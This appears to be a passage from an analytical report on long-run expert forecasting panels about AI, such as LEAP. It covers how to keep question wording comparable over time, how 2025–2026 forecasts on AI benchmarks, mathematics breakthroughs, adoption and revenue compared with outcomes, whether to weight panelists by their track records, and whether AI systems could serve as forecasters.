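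The outcome of a panel vote also depends on who counts as a panelist. Members of the public far outnumber the rest of LEAP's panel, so if everyone had one vote, the public could prevent a majority even when every expert and superforecaster agreed. The median expert's date is more than twenty years beyond the period LEAP's organizers have committed to, so a forecaster has to guess who will be voting in 2050 as well as what AI will be able to do.

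Organizers can reduce these problems by setting the voting rules when they first ask the question. They could name the eligible groups and their weights, and recruit a separate jury whose members make no forecasts on the question and so have no prize at stake. They should also publish the original members' vote beside the current members' vote. If only the current members' vote passes 50%, turnover may have decided the outcome.

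### Linking an old wording to a new one

The simplest way to keep answers comparable is to have a small core of questions that the organizers never edit. They should choose this core only after a trial, since they won't be able to correct its mistakes later. Hillygus and Snell recommend testing a proposed change on people outside the panel first. They also warn that question order, payment and the timing of a survey can affect answers, so the organizers need to keep those constant too.

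When a question has to change, the organizers can use both the old and new wordings for one wave. Suppose a panel of 200 experts has been forecasting AI-assisted work hours in 2030. In 2027 the organizers want the question to include hours in which an AI agent works unattended on a task that an employee gave it. They assign each wording to a random half of the panel.

| Wave | Old wording | New wording |
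|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | not asked |
| 2026 | 20% | not asked |
| 2027 | 23% (100 experts) | 29% (100 experts) |
| 2028 | not asked | 32% |

After adjusting for the change in wording, the forecast rose six points from 2026 to 2028. The unadjusted rise is 12 points, but in 2027 the new wording produced answers six points higher than the old. Subtracting that gap puts the 2028 forecast at 26% on the old scale.

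The analyst could instead assume that the new wording raises answers by a constant proportion. That gives 32 × 23/29, or 25.4%. The two methods nearly agree here, but they would diverge if forecasts later doubled, so the organizers should choose one before they see the results.

The link is less precise than it looks. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap between two groups of 100 has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the 2026 and 2027 answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for each expert's 2026 answer reduces the standard error to 1.7 points. Later waves don't remove this error, because any comparison between 2025 and 2035 still depends on the 2027 estimate, however many experts answer the new question in 2035. Three changes of wording, each with its own link, would bring the error to about 2.9 points. This is a good reason for a panel on slow change to save up small edits and make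 them all at once.

The organizers could get a standard error of about 0.9 points by asking all 200 experts both questions, if the two answers correlate at 0.8. But an expert who sees two similar questions on one page will assume that the organizers expect different answers. A good compromise is to ask everyone both questions in random order. The first answers give a clean comparison of the wordings, and analysts can check whether the second answers show the same difference before including them for extra precision.

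One overlapping wave may not be enough. Hillygus and Snell point out that continuing to give some respondents the original question preserves the old series. If the gap between the wordings grew from six points in 2027 to 12 in 2030, no single correction could join the two series. The growing gap would also mean that experts expected unattended agents to account for more of the total.

The organizers also need to archive each question with its definitions, baseline, instructions, scoring rule and the date of every edit, so that later analysts have them. Copies of LEAP's launch paper with the uncorrected "23% chance" are still online, so a reader comparing an old copy with a new one could think the finding had changed. For the AGI question, the archive should include samples of professional work from 2025. Otherwise, panelists in 2050 will have to remember or imagine how well a good accountant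 performed in 2025.

### Outcomes without a stable measure

Questions about observable quantities are the easiest to keep comparable. titotal considers LEAP's question about the share of US electricity that AI will use fairly clear-cut. Experts who disagree about what AI means for society can still agree on how many kilowatt-hours it uses, as long as the organizers have specified which data centers and which uses count.

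The loss of human influence has no such unit, but parts of it do. A panel could forecast how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation on welfare claims. That rate would fall if officials stopped checking the recommendations, but also if the recommendations improved. An audit with planted errors, like the one suggested earlier for managers, could show which was happening.

For the overall judgment, frozen wording with archived definitions is the best starting point. Suppose a panel in 2026 asks what share of important decisions in large companies people control, and the average answer is 90%. The experts take "control" to mean that a manager compares the options and picks one. By 2036 they take it to mean that a manager sets a goal and an AI system decides the rest, and they answer 85%. A random half of the 2036 panel is given the 2026 meaning and answers 40%. The frozen question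 alone would have shown a fall of five points instead of 50. Fixed descriptions of imaginary companies, similar to V-Dem's vignettes, could reveal the same shift in standards.

Intersubjective resolution is a poor choice here because panelists who have come to accept the new meaning of "control" will vote that little has changed.

All of these methods require someone to notice that the meaning has changed while people can still apply the old one. If the organizers' understanding changes along with the panel's, they won't think to write the second version. Even if they do, comparing the two versions can't settle which meaning of control is right. An expert who says 85% and one who says 40% may agree on every fact about how companies make decisions and disagree only about how much of the deciding people ought to do themselves.

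## Forecasts scored against outcomes in 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, enough short-term questions about AI had clear answers to compare forecasts with events. Most forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve. Their forecasts of how widely people would use AI were more accurate, and those forecasts matter more to a panel on slow change.

Murphy and colleagues plan to score LEAP's forecasts as questions resolve, and expect more precise results in 2027 and 2030. Todd has made the broadest comparison of the forecasts with outcomes so far. He joined the panel in August 2025, so he is assessing his own forecasts along with those of the other panelists. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, so they aren't a random sample.

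### Capabilities arrived early

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | LEAP's median expert, 2025: 75% by the end of 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd, 2025: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task at 80% reliability | LEAP's median expert, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
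| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assists | LEAP's median expert, 2025: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

The best FrontierMath score rose from about 1% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025, nearly five doublings in 14 months. LEAP showed its panelists a baseline of 19%, and the median expert expected about two more doublings by the end of 2030. Some slowing was inevitable, because a score can't double once it passes 50%. Todd thinks he made a related mistake by not fully accounting for the fact that, on a steady exponential trend, going from 2 to 4% is as big a step as going from 10 to 20%.

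The test also changed. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all of those errors had prevented a correct answer from being marked correct, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version, and a score of 40% would have meant solving 69% of the problems without errors. The real effect was probably smaller, but some of the jump from 40% to 94% may come from these corrections. The forecast was still far too low, since models scored above 75% over four years earlier than predicted.

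LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. Todd's 23% was well above the average forecast of LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only about a quarter of superforecasters expected scores of 60% or more on the benchmark's hard problems by 2030.

A group that expected faster progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, mostly recruits from its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Its forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high on a software-engineering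 test (88%, against 80.9%). So the pace of 2025 was foreseeable, at least a year ahead. Within the survey, however, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so these results don't imply that LEAP should recruit more enthusiasts.

The median forecasts for task length at the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR reported a result on May 8, while the panel was still answering. It passed the public's forecast and came within about 20 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

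The median forecast of 3.4 hours by December, up from 1.5 in April, implies doubling about every seven months. In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks only in 2030, which is harder to understand because each later doubling would then take 29 to 39 months. The two medians may come from different experts, and short tasks may be easier to extend. Still, the panel seems to have expected the recent trend to continue for eight months and then slow sharply.

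### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven unsolved math problems. Mathematicians had solved one by the time LEAP asked about them in 2025. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on September 8, presents the solution to another by proving that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. A group with about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof in 88 hours. Translating it into the proof-checking language Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the work as autonomous, under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

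On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result the same day.

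Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this outcome alone doesn't prove the panel wrong. The evidence against the panel is stronger because the benchmark forecasts were also too low. But these errors partly share a cause. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and anyone who guessed that it wouldn't would have been too low on every line of the table. The four errors are therefore not fully independent.

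Scoring can also exaggerate the failure by counting one surprise three times. If LEAP resolves all three dates as "yes", the median expert's Brier scores are 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040.

Many skeptics gave low forecasts partly because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. They thought this made the earlier dates almost impossible, whatever AI achieved. The panel as a whole may therefore have thought a correct proof by 2027 was more than 10% likely.

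Experts also disagreed widely. For 2027, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 3 to 20%, and a tenth of the experts gave 44.5% or more. Many of the high forecasters cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would do so within "a year or year and a half". One of the low forecasters cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis's timing was off by about two months, although another company was the first to solve one.

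This fits Todd's conclusion that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. That is fair for many of their claims about capabilities and revenue, but not all. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. In May 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, a period that runs until 2030.

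### Use grew more slowly than skill

According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. After allowing for LEAP's outdated baseline, this does not look like another underestimate.

| | Starting share | Share at the end of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, from the baseline panelists saw | 2% | 4% | 100% |
| Outcome, from the corrected baseline | 4.1% | 5.7% | 39% |

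The share was higher than forecasters expected because it had started higher. It grew more slowly than they expected, both in percentage points and relative to its starting level. An analyst who scored only the final level would conclude that panelists should raise their forecasts of adoption, but the growth figures suggest that they should expect slower growth.

Part of the apparent rise could be measurement error, because 5.7% lies inside the range of estimates behind the corrected baseline. One year of change also can't show whether the share is on course for the median forecast of 18% in 2030. The share would reach about 14% by then if it rose by 1.6 points a year, and about 30% if it grew by 39% a year.

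Revenue grew much faster than forecast. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. They too had seen an outdated baseline, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, since Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would give only $19.2 billion. In 2026, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by December, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

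Revenue can rise this quickly without a similar rise in assisted hours if existing users spend more, for example because one programmer now runs many AI agents, or if firms pay for work that AI does without an employee.

Large effects on GDP and employment hadn't appeared by October 2026, and Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, hadn't expected them by then. Their correct forecasts are weak evidence of skill, because anyone who assumed no change would have been just as right. LEAP's forecast for white-collar jobs will be a better test. The median expert expected 2% growth between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from a 4% fall to a 5% rise. LEAP has also asked what share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies will have a year of experience or less, with 2026 as the first target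 year.

The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated the public reaction. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast benchmarks better than real-world effects partly because they have better benchmark data to extrapolate from. If so, forecasts about institutions deserve even less trust than these, because data on institutions are scarcer still.

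### Did revisions come before the outcomes?

A panel can be wrong about levels and still be a useful indicator if its forecasts change before the statistics do. Checking this requires a question that people answered at least twice before its outcome was known, and very few AI questions meet that requirement so far.

AI Impacts' question about solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics comes closest. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI even odds of doing this by about 2050. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median date was about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years later. The two surveys had different respondents, and a four-year shift in such a distant date may be noise, but a leading indicator should have shifted sharply toward earlier dates.

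Forecasters may have moved in the right direction by the summer of 2026. LEAP experts' 10% forecast for the end of 2027, made about 2.3 years ahead, implies a yearly chance of roughly 4.5%. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recalls that top human and AI forecasters that summer gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of the year. With about five months left, that implies a yearly chance of about 12%. The second yearly figure is more than double the first, but the forecasts came from different groups, so the comparison can't establish that anyone's estimate rose. Even the higher estimate was much too low to warn anyone of the event.

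Metaculus forecasts had hardly caught up either. In June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was still December 2035. But only 17 people had answered, and the question requires an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

LEAP doesn't yet provide an answer. Its only published repeat of a question, in Wave 8, was about AI's overall impact by 2040, which no outcome will ever settle. Murphy and colleagues had said they might repeat the Millennium question after a year, but that year ended at about the time of OpenAI's announcement, so any repeat after September 8 would show only that experts had seen the news.

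Todd revised his forecasts as the results came in or afterward. He writes that he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025, when models had already passed his forecasts for the end of 2026. He is only one panelist, but the panel that forecast productivity in the 1990s also mostly waited for the statistics before revising.

The share of AI-assisted work is now LEAP's best candidate for testing whether the panel raises a forecast, such as the one for 2027, before adoption speeds up or only in the next wave. New figures should keep appearing until 2030, and the organizers would need to ask the panel for its forecasts before each one comes out.

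### Weighting panelists by their track record

Some panelists turned out to be much more accurate than others, so organizers may want to give the more accurate ones more weight on questions about 2040. The best evidence on whether to do this comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Kučinskas and colleagues (2025) scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute summarizes their study in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

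| Outcome | Chance given by subject experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score AI reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score AI reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but they overestimated some climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

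Kučinskas and colleagues then compared people's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and people with good short-term records were as divided about these risks as everyone else.

A formula shows what this means for weights. If organizers weight each panelist by accuracy,

weighted average − simple average = *r* × *v* × *s*,

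where *r* is the correlation between people's weights and their forecasts, *v* is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and *s* is the standard deviation of the forecasts. If *r* is zero, the weights leave the average where it was, apart from chance. They still cost precision: with *v* = 1, a panel of 300 is only about as informative as 150 equally weighted people.

The finding doesn't prove that skill is useless over long periods. Nobody knows yet which long-run estimates are correct, and the accurate forecasters on one side of the argument may be right. The tournament also had only 169 participants, too few to rule out a correlation of about 0.15. With *v* = 1 and forecasts that vary by 20 points, a correlation that size would shift the average by three points, as much as a slow trend might move it in several years.

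The overall scores also depend on the mix of questions. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters did not beat rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Someone who habitually expects little to happen would therefore score well overall but would have been badly wrong about AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but across the four AI outcomes in the table, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

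Even when panelists are scored only on AI questions, a good record on technical progress may not carry over to politics and culture. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people with the best records on AI earned them by extending technical trends, and did worse on political and cultural questions. For example, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, has been roughly right about technical progress, but wrongly predicted that China would centralize its AI laboratories by mid-2026. Nardo relies on a few prominent forecasts rather than a systematic measurement. The argument is still plausible, because correctly forecasting a score of 94% on FrontierMath doesn't show that a panelist can predict whether officials will keep checking an AI system's decisions.

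Changing the weights after each new score would also create a false trend. Suppose half the panel expects rapid change and averages 40% on a question about 2040, while the other half averages 20%, so the panel's average is 30%. After the 2026 results, the organizers raise the first group's share of the weight to three-quarters. The panel's figure rises to 35%, although no one has changed their forecast. Organizers who want to use track records should publish the weighted figure separately from the unweighted one and recalculate every earlier wave with the same weights.

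Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than selecting the best forecasters would have. The median forecast in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extrapolating the existing trend.

### AI forecasters as panelists

AI systems now forecast well enough over short horizons that they could serve as panelists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems' accuracy on its benchmark is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. But the Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how well they would do on today's questions.

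In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 1.25 points per question, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Metaculus scored 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions of this kind.

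Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such questions differ from those decision-makers ask, which involve new situations and scarce data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection applies directly to slow change. One of the benchmark's market questions was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can check that against climate records within weeks, but they will have no record of how much influence people have kept over large companies.

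A related complaint is that AI systems can copy existing forecasts. On some ForecastBench questions they see the current market price, and *The copier line* calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they saw, while none demonstrably beat it. AI's share of work hours in 2030 has no market price. The nearest substitute is the panel's own published median, and an AI forecaster that found and repeated it would make last year's consensus look better supported without adding evidence.

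The same analysis found that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale's reference point had moved, even though their underlying benchmark score had not changed since July 2024. A long series that tracks AI forecasters should keep the raw forecasts and outcomes so that analysts can recalculate every score on one scale.

Alexander reports that AI systems and human forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, which is the human forecasters' main weakness. Adding AI panelists would therefore have done little to correct LEAP's forecasts about mathematics. AI models have also had trouble with conditional questions, such as what would happen to employment if AI progress were rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute tested models about a year before Alexander wrote and found that they did significantly worse on such questions than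 on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

None of this shows that AI forecasters would do worse than experts on slow questions, and nobody knows how well the experts do on those either. But the experts can eventually build a record, since someone who forecast 2030 in 2025 may still be on the panel when the forecast resolves. Companies replace their models within months, so a model that makes a five-year forecast will be out of use long before the forecast resolves. Organizers would have to assume that later models forecast at least as well.

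For now, AI forecasters are more useful alongside a human panel than as members of it. Their weekly answers can show what someone would conclude from published information alone. Human experts may know unpublished things, such as how closely managers at their own company check what AI produces.

LEAP already has the material to test how much that knowledge improves forecasts. Its organizers could ask the same AI system to forecast the share of AI-assisted work twice, once from public sources alone and once with the panelists' written reasons added. If the reasons make its forecasts more accurate as the yearly figures come in, the experts are contributing something the AI system could not have found without them.
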